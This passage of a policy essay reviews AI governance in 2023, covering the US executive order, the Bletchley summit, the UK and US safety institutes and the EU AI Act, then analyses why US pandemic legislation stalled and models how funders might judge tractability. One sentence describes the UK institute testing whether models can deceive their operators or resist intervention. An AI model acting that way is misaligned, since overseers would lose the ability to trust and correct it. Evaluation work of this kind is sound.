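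The order also dealt with a gap in coordination. In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an interview published on 12 October, Collins, a former White House official, had said that no clear body coordinated the government's work on AI. Biden created a White House AI Council of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, chaired by his deputy chief of staff for policy. It was a committee rather than the new agency that Altman had proposed. Collins also gave a reason officials had taken up some of the extreme risks so readily. Engineered pathogens and cyberattacks were already national security priorities, so staff who had never ranked problems by importance and neglectedness could work on them without changing their view of the job.

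The order depended on later decisions by the executive branch and Congress. Agencies could carry it out only if they had the money, and it created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The Secretary of Commerce could raise or lower the thresholds. Above all, any later president could cancel the whole order with a signature, as President Trump did in January 2025. The Federal Register (2025) records the review of everything agencies had done under it.

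### The Bletchley summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had invited about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration (UK government, 2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya.

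*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It named deliberate misuse and failures of control as sources of that harm, and expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In March, Sunak's government had left AI to existing regulators, and the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction. By November, officials from 28 countries had accepted the declaration's language, a large change in what governments would say in public.

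The countries that signed the declaration committed to very little. They "resolve" to cooperate and to support a network of scientific research, and they "encourage" developers to be open, as suits the context, about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous abilities. Each country remained free to regulate as it liked. The declaration was not a treaty, so parliaments did not have to ratify it, and governments could ignore it without withdrawing. This was probably part of what it took to get China and the United States to accept the same text.

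A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It does not list China or any Chinese company. The participants agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. Governments would "plan" to invest in their own testing capacity and to share results with countries where companies would offer the models.

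The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" before release, and that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. In the joint statement, the participants only "recognised the importance" of working together on testing. Neither document specifies what would happen if a model did badly, and Axios pointed out that nobody had settled which models governments would test, or when. A company could refuse access, or allow testing and release the model regardless of the results.

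Some participants wanted much more. According to the UK government's summary, several said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, that governments should test models during training, and that AI running critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The participants left all of this for later summits in South Korea and France. They commissioned a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio, which was not to include policy recommendations. They spent most of their time at Bletchley agreeing on what the problem was, although the summary refers to "a narrow window" for decisive action before much more powerful models arrived the following year.

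### The British and American safety institutes

The testing plan needed a government body that could carry it out. Sunak had announced a British AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and his technology secretary sent Parliament the details a week later (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April, so it began with staff, a chair and some working relationships with the companies.

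The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasks the institute with evaluating advanced models, researching safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its evaluations would cover misuse for weapons and crime, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, including whether a model can deceive the people running it or resist their attempts to intervene. Ministers said the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. Its access to models depended on the companies, which had promised the Taskforce priority access. Ministers hoped the companies would give the institute the same access.

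The institute's funding was more secure than its powers. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce, which it said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. Not all of that money was for the institute, because the Taskforce's work on uses of AI in public services stayed with the technology department. Ministers promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the institute would also have priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers. No act of Parliament established the institute, so a later government could cut it, merge it or change its purpose. It is still part of the technology department and is now called the AI Security Institute.

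On 1 November, during the summit, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would set up the American institute. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide places for researchers to run tests, and support the department's work under the executive order. NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a consortium the next day. The announcement gave no budget and no power to demand a model from a company. Because the institute was part of NIST's response to the order, its future also depended on whether the next president kept the order in place.

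Congress had voted no dedicated money for the US AI Safety Institute by the end of 2023. On 5 January 2024, four senators asked for an initial $10 million (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation*, 2024). Three of them, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, were members of Schumer's AI group and each had a Horizon fellow. That fits the idea that placing staff in Congress helps with small, practical requests, although it does not show that a fellow wrote the letter. The 2024 appropriations bill then provided "up to $10 million" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*). This was less than a tenth of what the British government had put into its Taskforce, although the United States had far more AI companies to test.

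The institutes had value for longtermists beyond their legal powers, because staff who have learned to test for dangerous abilities can advise on a law when one becomes possible. Kingdon thought this kind of preparation had to come before a policy window. But an institute that depends on the goodwill of companies may hesitate to publish results that embarrass them, and at the end of 2023 neither institute had a track record to judge this by.

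### The December agreement on the EU AI Act

The European Union was the only one of these governments close to passing a binding law on advanced models. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act mainly regulated particular uses of AI, in areas such as medical devices, hiring and policing. ChatGPT did not fit this design well, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The law firm White & Case traces the rules for such models to the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023. Legislators could add these rules within months because they already had a bill to amend, whereas American advocates of licensing had to start from scratch.

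The rules nearly failed because France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. White & Case describes fears that regulation would hold back European companies. Negotiators settled the question early in the final talks, which began on 6 December, and the news service Agence Europe concluded that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The negotiators announced a provisional agreement on the whole Act on the night of 8 December.

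Under the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model would have to write technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the content used for training. Developers of the most powerful models, which might pose "systemic risk", would also have to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, keep the models secure and report their energy use. Until official technical standards existed, these developers could show compliance by following codes of practice. Companies, scientists and campaign groups would help the Commission write these codes, so much remained open to lobbying after the 2023 agreement.

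The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) loosely described the upper tier as models trained on large amounts of data with performance "well above the average". The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The American order required developers to report what they had done, while the European rules would require them to test their models and reduce the risks, regardless of any voluntary commitments.

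Penalties were also much heavier. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* listed fines for most violations of the Act's obligations of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For a company with €200 billion in turnover, 3 percent would be €6 billion. A new AI Office within the Commission would enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with advice from a panel of independent scientists.

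None of this was law on 31 December 2023. Officials still had to finish the text, and both the Parliament and the member states' governments had to adopt it. Four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law of this kind, so France, Germany and Italy would have needed only one ally. The rules for general-purpose models would then apply only 12 months after the Act came into force. Once the Act was adopted, though, no single leader could revoke it. The Commission would have to propose a change, and both the Parliament and a large majority of governments would have to agree.

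### What Congress did

Congress talked about AI a great deal in 2023. Schumer, with Heinrich, Rounds and Young, decided that ordinary committee hearings were too slow and held nine AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December, closed discussions at which senators listened to invited guests. Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came to the first, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had criticised the focus on extinction. When Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, all the guests raised their hands. Hawley objected to inviting the largest companies to advise senators in private.

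Later forums dealt with jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. One of the last two was about long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios", which few senators would have expected to discuss a year earlier. But agreeing that the government should have some role did not settle what law to pass, if any, and the forums had produced no major bill by the end of the year. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework was also still only a framework. In the October interview with Wiblin and Harris, Collins knew that both chambers had groups working on AI, but was "not super clear on what they're doing".

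Individual members of Congress introduced many AI bills. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 of them from the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, and drew on interviews with members, staff and industry leaders. It found that legislators and companies were coming to agree in some areas, but described the legislative environment as fragmented. Congress passed no general AI law in those two years, and none of the bills became a law requiring developers of advanced models to test them, report on them or obtain a licence.

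Only one or two in every hundred bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law, so perhaps two or three of the 150 would have passed even if AI had been an ordinary subject. Legislators also introduce bills to show interest or to prepare for a later session, and they put smaller provisions into the large defence and spending bills that Congress has to pass, as they did with the institute's $10 million. The count is therefore weak evidence that AI was an unusually difficult subject for Congress, and better evidence that a large rise in attention to AI did not make Congress much more productive than usual.

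### Legal force and ease of reversal

The American and British measures came quickly because a president, a few ministers or the companies could adopt them without a legislature. The same people or their successors could also drop them without one. The European rules needed agreement among many more people, so they were slower to adopt and would be harder to remove.

As of 31 December 2023, the table ranks the measures by their actual or expected legal force, and then by how hard they would be to reverse. The EU rules come first, although they were not yet law, because negotiators had agreed on the main points and adoption looked likely. If only duties already in force counted, the executive order would come first.

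| Rank | Measure | Whom it bound, and to do what | Legal force at the end of 2023 | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers, to document their models; for the most powerful, to test them and reduce risks | None yet; large fines once the rules apply | Before adoption, the Parliament or enough governments; afterwards, only new EU legislation |
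| 2 | Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies, to carry out its instructions; developers of the largest models, to report to the government | Binding on agencies; reporting duty due by 28 January 2024 | Any president, by signature; also Congress or the courts |
| 3 | US voluntary commitments | Fifteen companies, to test and protect future models | No direct duty; possible action over deception | Each company for itself |
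| 4 | UK AI Safety Institute | No company; its staff test models with the companies' consent | No powers over companies; conditional funding to the end of the decade | British ministers |
| 5 | US AI Safety Institute | No company; its staff develop standards and tests | No powers over companies; no dedicated funding | The Commerce Department or the president; Congress by refusing money |
| 6 | Bletchley testing arrangement | Ten countries, the EU and leading companies, to cooperate on testing | None | Any participant, by not cooperating |
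| 7 | Bletchley Declaration | Twenty-eight countries and the EU, to keep working together | None | Any signatory, by ignoring it |

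## Why pandemic legislation stalled after COVID-19

COVID-19 was a far larger focusing event than ChatGPT, and while the pandemic was still going on, American officials had a costed plan for the next one. Congress funded very little of it, and in September 2023 it let PAHPA lapse. Whether this should have discouraged longtermists from funding biosecurity depends on why the legislation stalled and whether the same obstacles would stop the measures they cared about most.

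### The $65 billion plan

Biden's officials set out their proposals in the White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021). They wanted the country to be able to design, test and review a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognising a threat, and to make enough for every American within 130 days. The COVID-19 vaccines had taken 314 days to design and test, which was the fastest ever. The plan would cost $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing spending.

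The officials estimated that COVID-19 had cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a similar pandemic every 20 years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. The plan would cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year, less than half of what the country was spending on missile defence.

Nearly two-thirds of the money, $41 billion, was for vaccines, treatments and tests. Only $2 billion, about 3 percent, was for laboratory safety, biosecurity and preventing catastrophic biological threats, the category closest to longtermists' worry about engineered pathogens. Longtermists could still have valued much of the rest, because a vaccine developed in 100 days is useful whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

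In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call* (2021), the president's science adviser, Eric Lander, said the administration would seek at least $15 billion through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority, and ask for the rest later. He said he was "very optimistic".

The $15 billion was already down from the $30 billion the White House had first proposed as part of Build Back Better, its large package of social and climate spending, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. The first House version of the package included $15.8 billion for preparedness. Democrats then halved the whole package, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion. According to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021), preparedness funding fell by 81 percent, to $3 billion. Funding for public health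 infrastructure, which included local health departments, clinics and nursing schools, fell by 55 percent, close to the cut in the package as a whole.

Preparedness probably suffered more because fewer people would have noticed the loss. Every congressional district has clinics and health workers, but nobody yet needs a vaccine for a disease that has not appeared. In Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022), Tom Frieden, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said that companies have no market for such a vaccine, so they do not make it unless the government pushes them.

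Guarding Against Pandemics, founded by Gabe Bankman-Fried, whose brother Sam ran FTX, lobbied Congress for the full request. Even so, the Democratic congressman Ritchie Torres told The Hill that preparedness had less organised advocacy than other issues, and that Congress "might be suffering from amnesia about the worst of COVID-19". Amnesia is a doubtful explanation, since COVID-19 was still killing about a thousand Americans a day that autumn. The package was shrinking, and legislators put other priorities ahead of preparedness.

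The House passed Build Back Better in November 2021, but it died in the Senate. The smaller law that replaced it in 2022 dealt mainly with climate, drug prices and taxes. In March 2022 Biden asked for even more pandemic preparedness funding, $88.2 billion over five years (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). Congress did not provide that either.

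### The law that passed in 2022

Congress was more willing to change how agencies worked than to give them large new sums. On 29 December 2022 Biden signed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, the first broad set of preparedness reforms since COVID-19 began. To write it, the Senate health committee drew on 41 bills and ideas from 35 senators. The Act created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy and made changes to the national stockpile, disease data, medical supply chains and the review of emergency drugs and tests. *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)* (Sekar, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes each section.

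One chapter dealt with biosafety and biosecurity. Its five sections covered controls on dangerous agents and toxins, the government's high-containment laboratories, the biosecurity advisory board, research on laboratory safety, and federally funded work on pathogens that scientists have made more dangerous.

The Act passed as part of a $1.7 trillion bill to fund the government. According to AAMC, an association of American medical schools, the vote was 68 to 29 in the Senate and 225 to 201 in the House, but many members who voted yes may have cared mainly about keeping the government open. The committee vote in March, which an earlier version won by a wide bipartisan margin, is a better measure of support for the Act itself.

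Patty Murray, the Act's main Democratic sponsor, said in a statement from her office that there was "more work to do" and promised to keep pressing for investment in public health. The Act changed several of PAHPA's programmes but left nearly all of PAHPA's expiry dates alone, so Congress had to return to the subject within nine months. By then it had already passed many of the ideas that both parties liked. Some members may have felt that they had dealt with pandemics, which is one of the reasons Kingdon gives for policy windows closing.

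### PAHPA's renewal in 2023

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024), Congress passed PAHPA in 2006 after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2005 hurricanes and a bird flu scare. It renewed the law in 2013, after the H1N1 influenza pandemic, and in 2019, after outbreaks of Ebola and Zika. With each renewal, legislators added lessons from the latest emergency. For example, H1N1 had mainly affected children, so the 2013 version included several measures on children's medical needs. After COVID-19, legislators had more lessons to draw on than they had for any earlier renewal.

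On 19 July 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved two Republican renewal bills on party-line votes. AAMC reports that the committee first adopted an amendment to keep authorised funding for CDC programmes at existing levels, and rejected a Democratic alternative to the whole renewal. The next day the Senate health committee approved a bipartisan bill by 17 votes to 3. Senators spent much of the meeting on Republican Rand Paul's amendment to ban federal money for gain-of-function research in China. The committee rejected it, and Paul and two other Republicans, Mike Braun and Tommy Tuberville, voted against the bill.

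The House committee had split over drug shortages. Hospitals were running short of common chemotherapy drugs that summer, and Democrats wanted to use the renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more power to deal with shortages. The Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, insisted on handling the issue separately. The Senate bill included a title on drug shortages. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House health subcommittee, later told Axios that the dispute had "kept us from getting Democrat votes for PAHPA".

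Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* describes a second obstacle that appeared in August. Chip Roy of Texas and other members of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative Republicans, urged Speaker Kevin McCarthy not to bring a renewal to a vote unless it cut funding, set up a commission on vaccine liability and made certain COVID-19 data public. Roy said in November that he was worried about giving the federal government more power to promote vaccines.

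PAHPA expired on 30 September. Three days later the House removed Speaker McCarthy, and it went three weeks without a replacement. In November more than 100 organisations asked congressional leaders for a five-year renewal by the end of the year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy had long funded, led the effort. A lobbyist who supported renewal told Axios that House Republicans "won't commit to anything", probably because they did not know how their members would vote.

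### What lapsed and what kept running

The lapse was less serious than it sounds, because Congress authorises programmes and funds them in separate laws. An authorisation sets a programme's purpose and spending limit, while an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year. Most of the provisions that expired in 2023 were authorisations, and Congress often continues to fund programmes after their authorisation runs out.

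A few legal powers had their own end dates, so Congress extended them in a series of stopgap and spending laws, first into January 2024, then to 8 March, then to the end of that year. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reauthorizing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)* records a further extension to September 2025. Reiling (2026), who works for a coalition that promotes global health research, wrote in March that many authorities still depended on temporary extensions.

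| Part of the system | What happened after September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Grants to hospitals and to state and local health departments | Authorisation expired; Congress continued to fund them |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for emergencies | Funding continued; Congress extended some of its powers to work with companies |
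| Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies | Funding continued |
| Power to reassign state and local staff during an emergency | Temporary extensions |
| Direct hiring for the disaster medical teams | Temporary extensions |
| Advisory committees on children, older people and people with disabilities | Temporary extensions |
| Changes to the law based on COVID-19 | None from the renewal; only those in the 2022 Act |

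Some budgets even grew. A spending package in March 2024 gave BARDA another $65 million and the stockpile another $15 million, according to Axios (2024), although the same package took back $4.3 billion in unspent COVID-19 money. Yearly health appropriations have continued since, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* covers a bill for 2027. In October 2026, ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for two advisory committees, including the one on children. (ASPR is the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the health department's emergency agency.)

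The lapse still mattered because a company deciding whether to spend ten years developing a drug that only the government will buy has reason to worry when the government's legal powers last a few months at a time. Money for new diseases also tends to arrive late. Reiling notes that BARDA has no dedicated, predictable budget for emerging infections and has relied mainly on emergency bills that Congress passes after an outbreak begins.

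### Weighing the causes

The drug shortage dispute is the best-documented cause of the House committee's split, because a leading Republican negotiator cited it, but it cannot explain the whole delay. The Senate committee's bill addressed drug shortages and still got 17 votes, so a deal on the issue was possible.

Anger over COVID-19 measures mattered because House Republicans had few votes to spare. Without Democratic support, they needed nearly every Republican, so a group as small as Roy and his allies could block the bill. Guthrie conceded to Axios that it was "difficult to pass anything without Democrat support". The backlash was much weaker in the Senate committee, where only three members voted no, and at least one of them wanted tighter rules on dangerous research.

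By late 2024 the parties had largely settled their differences. PAHPA came closest to renewal that December, when negotiators put it in a bipartisan health package and attached the package to a stopgap spending bill. Elon Musk and President-elect Trump then attacked the spending bill, mostly for its size and for provisions unrelated to pandemics, and House leaders replaced it with a much shorter one that left out the health package.

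Other health laws had similar trouble. Axios' *The expiring programs Congress needs to address* listed PAHPA in October 2024 alongside the SUPPORT Act, which funds work against opioid addiction, and PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad. The SUPPORT Act had also expired in 2023 despite backing from both parties, mainly because there was no larger bill to attach it to. PEPFAR was renewed for one year instead of the usual five after some Republicans alleged that its money was supporting abortions. These cases suggest that ordinary congressional gridlock explains much of PAHPA's trouble but not all of it, since Congress renewed the SUPPORT Act in December 2025 and had still not renewed PAHPA a year later.

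PAHPA had also lapsed before. Its first authorisations expired in 2011, about a year and a half before the 2013 renewal, and the next set expired about nine months before the 2019 renewal. The expiry in September 2023 was therefore weak evidence of waning support for pandemic policy, though a lapse of more than three years is stronger evidence.

Fading public concern is the explanation with the weakest direct evidence. Axios wrote in March 2024 that most of the country, and much of Congress, had "moved on from pandemics", which is plausible but is a journalist's impression. Low public concern would explain why members who disliked parts of the bill could wait at little risk to themselves. Congress had continued the funding, so no hospital closed and no stockpile emptied on 1 October 2023, and few voters would have known that anything had expired.

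### Cuts, new requests and another bill

In 2025 the threat to preparedness shifted from neglect in Congress to cuts by the executive branch. The Trump administration announced that it would eliminate about 10,000 jobs at the health department, including posts at the CDC and FDA. In August it began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The 2021 plan had relied heavily on such vaccine technologies because scientists can adapt them quickly to a new virus. Renewing PAHPA would not necessarily have prevented these cuts, since authorising a programme does not oblige an administration to run it well.

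Michael Osterholm, who directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, thinks the US is less prepared than it was a few years ago. In the CIDRAP commentary *The pandemic debate the US isn't having*, he complains that senators questioning Anthony Fauci, the best-known official of the COVID-19 years, repeated old arguments about the pandemic and hardly discussed the next one. He wanted an inquiry like the 9/11 Commission, but Congress never set one up. COVID-19 still gets attention in hearings like this one, but they focus on who was to blame.

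Federal health agencies' estimates of what they need have grown. On 15 July 2026 they published a budget for medical defences against pandemics, resistant bacteria and chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* gives the total as $53.3 billion for 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. BARDA's share would be $33.2 billion instead of $5.3 billion.

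The shortfall is about $11 billion a year, more than the 2021 plan would have cost annually, although the two plans cover different things. The figures are the agencies' professional judgement of what they need, and Congress has no duty to act on them. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the budget for lacking a coherent plan of action.

On 24 November 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced another renewal bill. They kept the initials but dropped the word "pandemic", renaming it the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act. In *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan talks about measles, flu, hospitals and local health departments, while Dunn talks about Ebola, Iran's nuclear ambitions and a suspected plague incident in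 Russia. The bill has a sponsor from each party, which is an improvement on the House bills of 2023.

The timing is poor because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and every unfinished bill expires then. Rand Paul, one of the three senators who voted against the 2023 bill, has chosen to be the senior Republican on the Senate health committee in the next Congress, according to Roll Call's *Health Care*.

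### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

International negotiators have had a similar experience. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on a pandemic treaty in early 2022, and their annual assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it does not bind anyone yet. *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) explains that countries cannot ratify the agreement until they agree on an annex on sharing pathogens.

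Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. During COVID-19, many poorer countries waited months longer than rich ones for vaccines, so they want firm guarantees of access.

The African countries and the European Union have each proposed a design. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, reports that both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, who may use them and on what conditions, and when a user's duty to share benefits begins. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

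In May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators another year. They ended a seventh round in July without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). In September they were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, though Ramakrishnan found delegates calm and saw some convergence (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, has since joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Governments have reaffirmed the new target, the assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

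The WHO pandemic agreement cannot make up for what Congress has failed to do, because the United States has left WHO. Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

The pandemic talks have taken nearly five years partly because governments are arguing over real obligations, with vaccines and company profits at stake. The AI declaration that 28 countries accepted at Bletchley required almost nothing of them, so a quick comparison between the two would be unfair to the pandemic negotiators.

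### Narrow measures against engineered pathogens

Most of the obstacles to PAHPA have no obvious connection to engineered pathogens. Legislators fought over the FDA's powers on drug shortages, the government's role in promoting vaccines and the CDC's budget. A rule about which experiments the government will fund, or which customers may buy synthetic DNA, raises none of these issues and costs the government little. Scientists and companies that would have to comply may still oppose such a rule, but the 2023 dispute gives almost no indication of how strong their opposition would be.

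Anger over COVID-19 may help efforts to restrict dangerous research. Many Republicans believe that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and Paul's amendment tried to restrict a kind of research that also worries biosecurity specialists. His fellow senators rejected it, and a ban limited to China would have left the same experiments legal elsewhere. Still, some of the people least willing to fund public health agencies are among the most willing to restrict risky experiments, so advocates of narrow rules could look for allies whom PAHPA's supporters would have dismissed.

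Narrow measures have fared better than broad ones. Congress passed the biosafety chapter of the PREVENT Pandemics Act nine months before it let PAHPA lapse. A month after the lapse, Biden included screening of synthetic DNA orders in his executive order on AI. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and only the first is a statute.

Narrow measures also depend partly on broad ones. The biosafety chapter became law because it was part of a huge spending bill, and when the December 2024 health package collapsed, its small provisions failed along with the large ones. Any rule also needs competent staff to enforce it, and the 2025 cuts left fewer people available.

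Rules on research and DNA sales can only lower the chance that someone releases an engineered pathogen. If someone does, survival may depend on early detection, good protective equipment and fast vaccines, which were the expensive parts of the 2021 plan. The stall is direct evidence that a donor would find it hard to get Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars on these. Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied for that money soon after the worst pandemic in a century, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the president had asked for it, and Congress still did not provide it.

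Supporters of broad preparedness are now appealing to national security. Sassmannshausen reported that health officials and drug company executives at the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2026 urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence" instead of optional health spending. Dunn's remarks about Russia and Iran make the same appeal. This argument might win over members of Congress who distrust public health agencies, but the 2021 plan had already compared its cost to that of missile defence, and that did not persuade Congress to pay for it.

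## Judging tractability when an issue is in the news

At the end of 2023, a longtermist funder could not judge the tractability of AI governance or biosecurity just from the fact that governments were acting on AI and Congress had let the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) lapse. Another lobbyist adds nothing to a bill that will pass anyway, and a bill that will probably fail may still be worth working on if hardly anyone else is trying.

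A simple model separates these questions:

value of extra policy work = (harm the measure would prevent) × (rise in its chance of adoption due to the work) × (durability) − (expected cost of backlash)

Durability is a number from 0 to 1. Backlash is harm that the campaign causes by provoking opponents. Neglectedness affects the second term, since one more person usually adds less to a bill that already has fifty capable people working on it.

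### Three cases

All the numbers in this table are illustrative. The three measures would prevent the same amount of harm, the funder can spend the same $1 million on any of them, and for the moment backlash has no downside.

| Measure (illustrative) | Chance of adoption without the extra work | Chance with it | Durability | Gain in the chance of a lasting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a quiet issue | 2% | 3% | 0.8 | 0.8 percentage points |
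| On a prominent issue | 40% | 44% | 0.25 | 1.0 percentage points |
| On a crowded issue | 60% | 61% | 0.25 | 0.25 percentage points |

If each measure would prevent 1,000 deaths, the $1 million saves 8 lives on average in the quiet case, 10 in the prominent case and 2.5 in the crowded one.

A measure on a quiet issue, such as a technical rule that few people have heard of, will probably fail, but if it passes, nobody is likely to bother repealing it. When an issue is prominent, politicians want to act and few advocates have a workable text, so extra help makes a big difference. But politicians are also in a hurry and use quick instruments that a successor can cancel. A year later, the same issue may be crowded because other funders have hired their own experts. A measure on a crowded issue has the best chance of passing of the three, but it is by far the worst use of the money.

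The quiet and prominent cases are close enough for a small change to reverse their order. The prominent measure is better only if its durability is above 0.2. Backlash could also reverse the order. Suppose the campaign on the prominent issue raises by 1 percentage point the chance that opponents pass an equally durable law that does as much harm as the measure would prevent. That subtracts 0.25 points and leaves 0.75, slightly less than the quiet case.

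### Attention and backlash

Opponents sometimes gain more from attention than the people who welcomed it. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) found that state legislators introduce about 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled. The shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening them. Someone who counted bills would have seen a policy window for gun control, but the laws that passed mostly loosened restrictions.

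Guns divide Americans along party lines much more than AI did in 2023, so the doubling is a poor estimate for AI policy, though it shows that the backlash term can be large. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change. He coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. Three of the five years with the most articles were 2016, 2017 and 2019, and the subject had spread from civil rights to health, trade and immigration. Journalists' growing fondness for the word may explain part of that rise. Patashnik also notes that backlash often fails to reverse a policy, because dismantling an existing programme is hard.

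It is less clear what happens after attention fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". As *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises it, an event causes sudden alarm, then interest declines as people learn what the solutions would cost. Thomas Birkland, whose *After Disaster* compares the political results of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, is more hopeful about what can last. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. But many disasters change nothing, and DeLeo and colleagues stress that nobody can know beforehand which ones will lead to change.

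Nearly all of this research is about sudden physical disasters, whereas ChatGPT was a product launch. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* argues that such launches count as focusing events, but there are few earlier ones to compare ChatGPT's with. COVID-19 doesn't fit the research well either, because it spread for weeks before most Americans paid attention and experts had long expected something like it.

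### How long measures last

There is better evidence on durability than on the other inputs. It covers more than 800 US state referendums since 1900 that passed or failed by less than 2.5 percentage points, so chance played a large part in the results. Judging by those old enough to check, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in place a hundred years later. Just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed were also in place by then, because supporters often tried again and won.

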